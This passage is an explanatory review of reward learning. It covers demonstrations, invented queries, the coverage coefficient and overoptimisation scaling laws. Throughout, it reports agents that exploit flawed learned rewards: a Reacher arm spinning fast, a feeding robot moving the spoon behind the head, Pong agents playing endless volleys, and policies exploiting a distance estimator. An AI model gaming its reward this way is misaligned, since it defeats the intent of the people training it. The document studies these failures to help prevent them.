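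With three times as much training, the policy using the X-shaped reward reached 0.08 from the unfamiliar starting points too. The reward was highest close to the right place, where the four paths met, but the policy had lacked guidance on the way there. This is a milder failure than the one on the line, where more training would only take the agent to 10 more reliably.

Szot and colleagues propose an alternative that trains a policy on the current reward, compares the policy's actions with the expert's, and adjusts the reward to bring the two closer together. Because the policy explores while it trains, the adjustments also affect the reward in states the expert never visited. The resulting reward looked like a bowl centred on the goal, and policies trained on it from unfamiliar starting points ended at 0.04.

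A harder test used 100 demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for targets inside a 20 cm cube. When the researchers trained new policies on targets from the same cube, the new method succeeded 100% of the time and the adversarial method 96%. They then drew targets from a 55 cm cube, and the original cube fills about 5% of that space. Success fell to 76% with the new method and 34% with the adversarial one. Policies that only imitated the demonstrations succeeded 35% to 37% of the time, so the adversarial method's reward gave no advantage over imitation in this setting.

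The same demonstrations thus produced rewards of very different quality, even though the rewards scored almost the same in a test on familiar targets. It is uncertain how far the new method's advantage extends. In a reaching task, the right reward away from the demonstrations is a smooth continuation of the reward near them, whereas on the line, smoothly continuing the expert's scores misleads the agent.

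### Random behaviour alone

A random policy visits many states that an expert avoids, but it may rarely succeed. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 50,000 attempts contain about 50 successes. In 99.8% of randomly chosen pairs, both attempts fail, so comparing them gives no information about what success looks like.

In *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a simulated world with three objects at a time. Its 256 possible goals are given in words, such as "grasp red cat" or "grow green animal". At the end of each episode, a program lists the goals that the agent has achieved, and a reward function learns from these labels to recognise success. The researchers first trained the reward function on 50,000 trajectories from a policy that acted at random, but it performed poorly because some goals had too few positive examples. To grow a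 plant, for example, the agent has to bring it water, and random movements rarely achieve that.

Karch and colleagues replaced the random data with another 50,000 trajectories from an agent that had learned alongside its own reward function, and used these to study the reward function separately from the policy. The number of trajectories was the same, so the improvement must have come from their content. The size of the improvement is unknown because they do not give scores for the random version.

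Relabelling can get around the shortage of successes. In *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, Li and Zitnik (2025) used two million steps of random movement to train a simulated robot arm to reach a target without passing through a box. They treated the place where each recording ended as the target, so every recording became a success. They also made two copies of each recording, one with an imaginary box that the arm had avoided and one with a box that it had entered, and labelled them accordingly. In tests with boxes of the largest width used in training, the arm reached 99% of its targets and spent about 5% of its steps inside the box. The failures were useful for training, since using only the copies in which the arm avoided the box gave far worse results.

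Li and Zitnik then replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the random data with expert trajectories. This made little difference to how well the arm avoided boxes of familiar or slightly larger size. When boxes were 25% to 50% wider than any in training, the expert data helped the arm avoid them but made it reach the target less often. The suggested explanation is that the experts kept a wide distance from the box. An arm that copies this habit is safer around large boxes but has to take a longer route within the same time limit. The method trains a policy directly, without a reward model, so the result is only indirect evidence about learned rewards, but it shows that expert data can pass on a habit along with the skill.

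### Mixing expert and weaker behaviour

The most detailed evidence on combining preferences with demonstrations comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari video games without showing them the score. They trained a reward model on comparisons between clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program made the comparisons using the hidden score, so human labelling errors did not affect those results. The largest labelling schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. An expert game tester supplied three to nine episodes of play for each game.

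The policy began by imitating these demonstrations and kept a preference for the expert's actions later on. This affected the reward model indirectly, because the clips for comparison came from the policy's own play, and a better policy reaches more interesting parts of the game. In some runs, the researchers also used the demonstrations to create labels. They paired each clip from the agent's first attempts with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically marked the demonstration clip as better. This added 1,000 labels to the initial 500 without taking any of an evaluator's time.

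| Game | Demonstrator's average score | Effect of demonstrations | Effect of adding automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | Large gain | Gain |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | Large gain | Gain |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | Large gain | Gain |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | Large gain | No clear difference |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Pong | −8 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
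| Seaquest | 74,374 | Possibly harmful | No clear difference |
| Enduro | 641 | Harmful | No clear difference |
| Breakout | 38 | No clear difference | Harmful |

Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Points are so rare in these games that neither clip in a typical pair contains any, so the evaluator has to mark the two as equal. Karch and colleagues faced the same shortage of successes. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance considerably, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. In Q*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

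In the racing game Enduro, the demonstrator played badly. Agents trained without demonstrations scored about 1,600, two and a half times the demonstrator's average. The harm from demonstrations seems to have come from imitation, not the reward model, because performance improved when the researchers gradually removed the policy's preference for the demonstrator's actions. The same change lowered performance in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the demonstrator was worth imitating.

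The automatic labels helped in the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had chosen because they are hard to explore. In Private Eye, the agent performed worse than pure imitation when it learned only from comparisons between its own clips, but adding the automatic labels made it outperform pure imitation. This is probably because the agent's early clips were nearly all equally unrewarding, so only comparisons with expert play were informative.

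In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The best strategy is to open a tunnel so that the ball clears many bricks from behind the wall, but the demonstrator never did this. Ibarz and colleagues blame the harm from automatic labels on the low quality of these demonstrations. This is plausible, because labels that teach a reward model to favour play resembling the demonstrator's would not teach it to favour tunnelling. However, the evidence is thin, because scores varied widely with whether the agent happened to discover tunnelling, and each setup had only three runs. The demonstrator also lost at Pong on average, yet the automatic labels did no clear damage there. The quality of the demonstrator may matter less than whether the best strategy looks different from anything in the demonstrations.

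Behaviour of middling quality is also useful. Ibarz and colleagues note that because error-free comparisons give only the order of the clips, the reward model can learn how far apart two rewards are only if it sees pairs linked by rewards in between. A dataset of only perfect and hopeless behaviour would lack those links. The researchers also tried comparing demonstration clips with each other to widen the reward model's coverage, but performance stayed the same.

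The mixture used labels efficiently. The researchers scored all nine games on a common scale, from random play to the best result in any setup. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, even the lowest game score was above the median for agents that had 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. But the initial mixture was not enough by itself. The reward models also received labels on the agent's latest play throughout training, and frozen copies did much worse in several games.

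Adding poor behaviour does worsen performance in some tasks. Żołna and colleagues doubled the recordings for four simulated control tasks by adding only low-scoring episodes. A policy trained to imitate all the recordings got worse in every task, by as much as 37%. A policy trained using a learned reward to pick out the good parts improved by 10% and 1% in two tasks and got worse by 13% and 27% in the other two.

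Labelled trajectories can also vary widely in skill without covering a wide range of situations. The feeding robot's trajectories ranged from expert to very poor, but they did not train the reward model to give a lower reward when the spoon was behind the head.

### Invented behaviour

A computer can generate situations that are missing from the recorded behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". This method constructs trajectories that nobody has carried out for a user to label.

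They illustrate this with the trolley problem from moral philosophy. A train is heading towards some people, and the driver can divert it onto another track. A consequentialist reward function favours whichever track has fewer people on it. A deontological one penalises diverting the train towards anyone, even to save a larger number. Suppose every labelled situation had either an empty track or fewer people on the current track than on the other. Both reward functions would recommend the same choices, so the labels could not distinguish between them. A label would distinguish between them if there were more people on the current track than on the other, and at least one person on the other. This situation almost never occurs in ordinary operation, so the computer has to invent it.

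ReQueST first needs a model of the environment that predicts what each action leads to. A program uses this model to search for trajectories that would be useful to label. The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict these marks. The reward for a step is the average of the values assigned to the three marks, weighted by their predicted probabilities. In one test, a good step was worth 1, an unsafe one −10 and a neutral one 0, so a step with a predicted 50% chance of being good and 10% chance of being unsafe had a reward of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied, and an agent acts in the real environment only after that.

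The search looks for four types of trajectory:

- Trajectories on which the networks disagree most, because a label there is likely to change their predictions.
- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward, to find behaviour that the reward model wrongly considers good.
- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour, which are rare in ordinary data.
- Trajectories that differ most from those already labelled, whatever their predicted reward.

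On the line from 0 to 10, a search for the highest predicted reward after training on the expert's walk would pick position 10. The user would score it −3, which would disprove the rule "position minus 7" before any agent acted on it.

In one ReQueST experiment, an agent had to cross a square map to a goal region while avoiding a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner. The initial demonstrations contained neutral states on the way to the goal and good states at the goal, and from these the reward model extrapolated even higher rewards further up and to the right. ReQueST's first high-reward queries were therefore in the upper right corner. After the user labelled them neutral, later high-reward queries clustered inside the goal region.

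Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines whose labels could cover only what an agent did in the training environment. One followed a policy that maximised the current learned reward, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and the other moved at random. In the test, the agent started in the upper right corner, near the trap, and neither baseline ever succeeded. Their reward models detected no unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected them all, and its agent never entered the trap.

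The random baseline shows that random behaviour does not always give broad coverage. The agent could move at most 0.01 per step on a map one unit wide. Random moves mostly cancel out, so over a 1,000-step episode they carry the agent around 0.3 or less, while the opposite corner is 1.4 away.

Much of ReQueST's success in this test came from being able to query any point on the map. Each query was a single jump from the start to an arbitrary position, which no real agent could have made. When Reddy and colleagues let a baseline query random positions in the same way, it also learned, but more slowly. In a simulated car-racing game, the choice of queries mattered more, and ReQueST clearly outperformed random trajectories from the environment model. Leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most there, because a car seldom leaves the road unless something makes it. On the map, only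 leaving out the queries about disagreement made a difference.

Invented behaviour also has to make sense to the person labelling it. ReQueST therefore looks for trajectories that maximise

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the trajectory under the environment model)

A higher λ favours realistic trajectories. On the map, a λ of zero was essential. In the racing game, where the user judges images, results were best when every trajectory had to obey the environment model, because unrestricted searches produced images that were impossible to interpret.

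To estimate the best achievable performance, the researchers trained a reference reward model on 100 expert and 100 random trajectories, with a balance of good, unsafe and neutral steps. Their use of this model as an upper bound is consistent with the idea that mixing sources helps. But they did not train comparable models on expert or random trajectories alone, so we can't tell how much the mixture improves performance.

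The experiments favour ReQueST in several ways. The users were programs that labelled each step from the true reward, so they never misjudged a strange trajectory. The environment models also already covered the situations in the tests. For the map, the researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand. In a third experiment, on recognising handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, but the model that generated the queries had learned from all ten. When the map and digit tests used the same starting conditions as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Inventing behaviour is worth the effort when the agent will face situations that ordinary training does not reach.

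Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent used a camera to find and collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours in the arena, with instructions to explore it thoroughly and not just collect apples. A neural network learned from these recordings to predict what the camera would show after each action. Another contractor watched clips of invented behaviour and drew a curve for each one to show how the reward should rise and fall. This contractor spent 10 hours drawing 500 curves for clips of random actions and 200 for clips that the first reward model had scored especially high or low.

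The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, and the process involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Most of those falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The researchers still wrote part of the reward by hand. The curves tracked the distance to the nearest apple, so an agent could have done best by standing next to one. To prevent this, they added a large bonus for the sudden drop in predicted reward when an apple disappears. About 94% of the human time went into modelling the environment, which would be a lot of time for a single task, but the same model could be used for others.

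Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, collected new curves from the contractors, and trained everything again. The agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had given negative rewards for coming close to the edge, and these labels on near misses were apparently enough to teach the agent to avoid falling without any examples of a fall.

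## Why a reward model can predict labels well and still train a bad policy

Engineers usually check a reward model's accuracy on labels that they set aside before training. A high score on this test is good evidence about behaviour like that in the dataset. But a policy trained on the reward model behaves differently, and the reward model can be much less accurate there. The argument has four steps:

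1. Accuracy on held-out labels is an average over the behaviour in the dataset. Errors on rare behaviour hardly affect it, and errors on absent behaviour do not affect it at all.
2. Training changes how often the policy produces each kind of behaviour.
3. Training favours whatever scores highly, so it favours behaviour that the reward model overrates.
4. The policy's true reward can therefore depend mostly on errors that the test barely counted.

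A test of accuracy counts overrating and underrating an answer as equal errors, but overrating does more damage. If a reward model scores a bad answer too high, the policy may give that answer almost every time. The policy rarely gives a good answer that is scored too low, so the designers miss an improvement.

The argument does not apply when the policy stays close enough to the data for the test to remain informative, or when the reward model happens to be right about the new behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the difference in prediction quality between the training data and the trained policy's answers the "reward-model generalization gap". The size of this gap depends partly on how far the policy has moved.

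### The coverage coefficient

The *coverage coefficient* measures how far a policy has moved from the labelled data. For each possible answer *y*, divide the probability π(y) that the policy gives it by its share D(y) of the data. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios:

C = max over all y of π(y) / D(y)

If an answer makes up 1% of the data and 30% of the policy's output, C is at least 30. If the policy produces an answer that could never appear in the data, C is infinite.

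Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on answer *y*. The average error under the policy is the sum of π(y)e(y) over all answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by D(y) gives

error under the policy = Σ [π(y)/D(y)] × D(y)e(y) ≤ C × Σ D(y)e(y) = C × error on the data

The inequality holds because no ratio is larger than C. If C is 2, the average error can at most double. If C is 1,000, an average error of 0.01 on the data can be as high as 10 under the policy. The actual error may be far lower if the reward model is accurate on the answers that became more common.

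Theorists use several versions of this coefficient. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) distinguishes methods that need data covering every policy they might choose from methods that need data covering only one good policy. The second kind typically lower their estimates where the data are thin. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) describes a dataset that covers nearly optimal answers well and poor answers badly. The reward model can then score poor answers too highly and push the policy toward them, even though the data contain plenty of good behaviour.

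### One rare answer

Suppose one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of both the labelled data and the reference model's output. Its true reward is −5, but the reward model scores it +5. The reward model correctly gives all other answers 0. The error on the rare answer is 10, so the average error on the data is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

This error would barely lower the model's accuracy on a held-out test. If the other answers differed very slightly in true reward and the model ranked them all correctly, its accuracy on random pairs would be about 99.8%. A test set made from 60 answers would have a 94% chance of containing no example of the rare kind.

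Now an engineer trains a policy on this reward model with a KL penalty of weight β. As before, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(score/β) and rescales them. With β at 0.5, the multiplier for the rare answer is exp(10), about 22,000. Multiplying its reference probability of 0.001 by 22,000 gives 22, compared with 0.999 for all the other answers together. After rescaling, the policy gives the rare answer about 96% of the time (22/(22 + 0.999)).

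| KL weight β | Share of the rare answer | Coverage coefficient | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 957 | 4.78 | −4.78 |
| 1 | 13% | 129 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 12 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

In every row, the average error under the policy equals the coverage coefficient times 0.01. At β = 0.5, for example, both are 9.57. The error reaches its ceiling here because all of it falls on the answer whose frequency grew most. This example therefore rules out any proof of a lower ceiling from the coefficient and the average error alone.

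The share of the rare answer changes so sharply because the formula exponentiates the score. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes, a shift in the learned reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by exp(shift/β). The error of 10 multiplies the odds of the bad answer by about 485 million when β is 0.5 and by 7.4 when β is 5. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that ordinary average error is therefore poorly suited to reward models. The errors that matter are those on the answers that the exponential weights most heavily.

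### What a stronger penalty costs

A penalty weight β of 5 makes the bad answer nearly harmless, but it would suppress a good one just as strongly. Suppose the rare answer were truly worth +5. The reward model's scores would be the same, so the policies would be too. The average true reward would be 4.78 with β at 0.5 but only 0.01 with β at 5, a loss of more than 99% of the available improvement.

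A larger KL penalty coefficient β also limits improvement on more common answers. Suppose an answer with a true reward of 1 makes up 10% of the reference model's output, and all other answers have a reward of 0. Training with a correct reward model raises that answer's share to 45% when β is 0.5, but only to 12% when β is 5. Designers must choose β without knowing which high scores are errors.

The penalty also measures distance from the reference model, which may differ from whatever produced the labelled answers. If an older model wrote those answers, a policy can stay close to its reference model and still give answers that resemble few of the labelled ones.

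### A bound for reward shift

The largest ratio can exaggerate the danger, since a single answer determines it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average instead. They square the ratio for each combination of prompt and answer, average the squares over the reward model's training data, and take the square root. They then prove that

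reward-shift error ≤ averaged coverage coefficient × root-mean-square error on the data

Root-mean-square error also gives extra weight to large errors, because it squares each error before averaging. In the rare-answer example it is 0.316. With β at 0.5, the averaged coefficient is 30.2 and the ceiling is again 9.57. With β at 5, the averaged coefficient is only 1.001, but the ceiling is 0.32, about twelve times the actual error of 0.027. The averaged version is therefore not always tighter, and it is loose when a few large errors account for most of the total.

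The reward shift is one of three parts in their full bound on the gap between the objective an engineer measures for a policy and the objective under the true reward. Another part is sampling error, which shrinks as the engineer tests more prompts and more answers per prompt. The remaining part comes from a shortcut in the KL penalty. Training programs estimate the penalty from the logarithm of π(y) divided by the reference model's probability. They often clip this value to lie between −τ and τ, because rare extreme values make training unstable. Clipping introduces an error of at most

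β × average amount by which the size of the logarithm exceeds τ

In the rare-answer example with β at 0.5, the logarithm for the bad answer is log 957, or 6.9. If τ is 5, clipping lowers this value by 1.9 for 96% of the policy's answers, so the measured penalty is 0.89 too low. A policy that has moved far from its reference model then looks better than it is.

Extra test prompts reduce neither the reward-shift part nor the clipping part. Tang and colleagues suggest that more preference data could reduce the reward shift in two ways. More relevant labels can lower the error on the data, and labels on behaviour closer to the policy's can lower the coverage coefficient. They also show that the coefficient is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for answers. An engineer can therefore check separately whether users are asking new kinds of questions and whether the policy is giving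 new kinds of answers.

The bound is more useful for this sort of diagnosis than for certifying a real system. The root-mean-square error compares the reward model with the true reward, which nobody can observe from comparisons alone. The proof also assumes that the policy does nothing that had zero probability under the data distribution. Otherwise, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

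### Three robots with accurate reward models

Tien and colleagues demonstrated the problem in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. Feeding is the spoon task described earlier. In Itch Scratching, a robot has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. The researchers chose tasks in which reward misidentification occurs, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it is.

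The researchers trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories. A program made the comparisons using the true reward. In the main experiment, the reward model received all the information needed to calculate that reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three runs.

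| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models were about as accurate on the test data as on the training data, so they had not simply memorised the training data. Reinforcement learning also found behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. Under the true reward, the same two policies scored −42.7 and −5.6, respectively. The learned reward also ranked the worse policy higher in the other two tasks.

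The number of comparisons makes the data look more varied than they probably were. There are exactly 52,326 possible pairs among 324 trajectories, so the labels may come from comparing every pair among only a few hundred attempts at each task.

In Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But fast movement correlated with slightly higher reward in the labelled data, so the model learned a small positive weight for speed. The labelled trajectories did not include very fast spinning, and at those speeds the small weight produced a large reward.

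The Feeding reward gave a higher score for moving the spoon behind the person's head because it used the signed distance between spoon and mouth. In simplified form, a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth would score −10, a spoon at the mouth 0, and a spoon 10 cm behind it +10. This is the same error as the rule "position minus 7" on the line.

The Itch Scratching reward had a similar directional error. It also gave too much weight to the movement of two joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch without scratching it.

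### What makes misidentification worse

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiments with changes to the reward models' inputs and labels. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the arm's actions, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. Removing these distractor features greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers added more of them back. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. A larger reward model did not reliably help either.

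Next they added four kinds of noise to the preferences, one at a time:

- The evaluator chose at random with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model.
- The evaluator gave less weight to the earlier parts of a trajectory.
- The evaluator skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor.
- The evaluator gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The reward models' test accuracy stayed high while the policies became much worse. Accuracy was at least as high with random choices or with skipped pairs as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

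The researchers also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards with EPIC, a method that compares rewards on a chosen set of states and actions. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect labels on the states and actions in the labelled data, but further from it on those the policies visited. This supports the argument more directly than a low success rate does, because it compares the same rewards on both sets of states and actions.

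Hidden information caused another failure in Feeding. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even when the policy could not observe the food, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the robot's ability to do the task. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that the signed-distance failure depends on details of the set-up.

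In the Itch Scratching task, the reward model had all the information it needed but could not combine it correctly. A successful scratch requires contact near the itch, enough movement since the last contact, and limited force. Adding labels, enlarging the model, using perfect preferences and removing distractors all failed to produce a policy that scratched the itch. Adding an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred sharply improved performance.

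They also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the labelled data. A second neural network estimated the distance, but the policy learned to exploit that network's errors too, so performance fell further. The formula for the rare answer assumes that the program can compute the penalty exactly, but when a robot's actions affect which states it reaches, the program has to learn to estimate the distance.

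### CoinRun: a correct reward and the wrong goal

The coin-collecting agent of Langosco and colleagues fails in a way that looks similar, but its reward was correct, so more training on the same reward in levels with the coin elsewhere could correct its behaviour. The Feeding robot's learned reward is itself wrong, and more training on it would only make the robot better at moving the spoon behind the head.

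Langosco and colleagues got the agent to ignore the coin much less often without changing the reward or adding labels. They placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and doing so in more levels helped further.

An agent that ignores the coin can still hit it by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them. A program that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes.

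They then turned CoinRun into a reward-learning problem by training a model to recognise the reward from recorded images. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end fitted the original levels equally well. Their algorithm constructed both candidates using unlabelled images from the new levels, and a person chose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of the test levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, without the human choice, collected it in 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary and the test covers a single game, but the experiment shows that a little human input can be enough once somebody has identified the ambiguity.

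### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a language-model policy moves further from its starting point. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human evaluators and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels, and then optimised policies on the smaller models' scores.

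They optimised with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. They called this *overoptimisation*.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The change in gold reward followed these formulas:

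best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, *a* describes the early gain and *b* the damage that builds up later. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

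With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at a distance of 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes from choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall to zero at a divergence of 25, which takes about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach large divergences without generating that many answers, because each update starts from the previous policy.

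Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than fitting a curve to known results. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so their policies lost less gold reward. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It did not produce a better policy at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

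Random noise in the scores does not necessarily explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing high scores then selects partly for noise, so the true reward still rises, but by less than the score. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, the true reward rises half as much as the score on average. Gao and colleagues therefore think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model continues to reward length after extra words have stopped helping.

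Their gold reward was a model with the same architecture as the models trying to predict it, so the results may not carry over exactly to human judgement. The experiment also could not measure any difference between the gold reward and what people wanted.

### Later tests of the formulas

Some methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *RePO* (2025) obtained a good fit for another such method. Because that method has no reference model, *RePO* measured distance by the average gap between preferred and rejected answers. The formula therefore applies beyond the original experiments, though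 *a* and *b* have to be estimated again for each new set-up.

Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped, but they had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. When the labels are the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the predicted gain by only about 40%. The formula also suggests increasing K in line with log M. Allowing less movement wastes information from the labels, and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

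The tests of the claim about labels used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest model, with noise-free labels and best-of-n, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A formula based on log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so this result hardly distinguishes between the two. Both were much better than assuming that the gain grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, which explained 57%. The tests involved choosing or reweighting answers from a fixed pool, not training new policies. The results support rapidly diminishing returns from labels more strongly than they support any exact rule for setting K.

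This rise and fall also occurs in newer systems. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for counselling and story-writing. The models' reward-model scores kept rising, but their results on outside benchmarks eventually fell.

### What held-out accuracy can still predict

Held-out tests are useful for rejecting poor reward models. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance, and optimising policies against them brought little gain. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out labels withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data. Those models all learned from the same kind of data, so their test results are easier to compare than results from different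 datasets.

Among competent reward models, higher accuracy may do little to improve the trained policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on a public benchmark with the quality of policies trained with them by reinforcement learning. Low scores were a rough sign of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

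How well a reward model matches the policy could matter more than its benchmark score. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, policy performance dropped significantly when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than the policy. It dropped most when the two started from different language models, and then even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy.

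## Labels collected while the agent is still learning

A policy changes as it trains, so labels on its early behaviour become less relevant. One remedy is for evaluators to keep labelling the policy's latest behaviour while engineers keep refitting the reward model. Researchers call labels gathered this way *online*, and labels gathered before training *offline*.

In this loop, evaluators label the states that the current policy visits. On the line from 0 to 10, they would label positions 8, 9 and 10 once the agent walked past the goal at 7, and refitting the reward model on those labels would bring the agent back. Nobody would have to guess beforehand that those positions mattered. Once the agent returned, however, almost all new labels would come from around 7.

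Engineers usually collect labels fastest at the start. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate at which they asked for labels each time the number of training steps doubled, because they wanted a good reward model early on but also needed to adapt it as the agent reached new states. Ibarz and colleagues refitted their reward model every 100,000 steps during 50 million steps of training. By the end, they were collecting labels at about one-eleventh of the initial rate. By their formula, nearly half of the labels after the first batch came from the first fifth of training.

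### Guiding one agent or defining the task

Collecting labels during training can produce a good policy without producing a good reward function. While labels keep arriving, the reward model only has to be right about what the policy does now and what it might do next. Evaluators can correct other errors if the policy's behavior later exposes them. A reward model used to train new agents from scratch must also be right about their clumsy first attempts and about strategies that the original agent never found.

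Leike and colleagues hoped for reward models of this more general kind. They argued that separating the objective from the behaviour lets engineers switch to more capable agents as algorithms improve. They also wanted the reward model to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, so it can steer the agent towards good states and away from bad ones.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely go through RLHF only once, and developers keep updating the preference data and reward models. But *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, uses an existing open reward model and collects no new labels. Training with that reward model is the recipe's last stage, which limits how long the policy trains on a reward it could exploit.

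A retraining test can show whether a reward model works for new agents. Researchers freeze the finished reward model, train a new agent on it from scratch, and score that agent with the true reward.

### Pong with early labels only

Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. In their Atari experiments, a program generated about 5,500 labels from the hidden game score. In Pong, where a player wins a point when the opponent misses the ball, agents trained on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

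Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the states an agent visits change as it learns. The missing part was probably the value of winning a point. An untrained player constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so early clips contain plenty of evidence about losing points but very little about winning them.

### Frozen reward models in Atari

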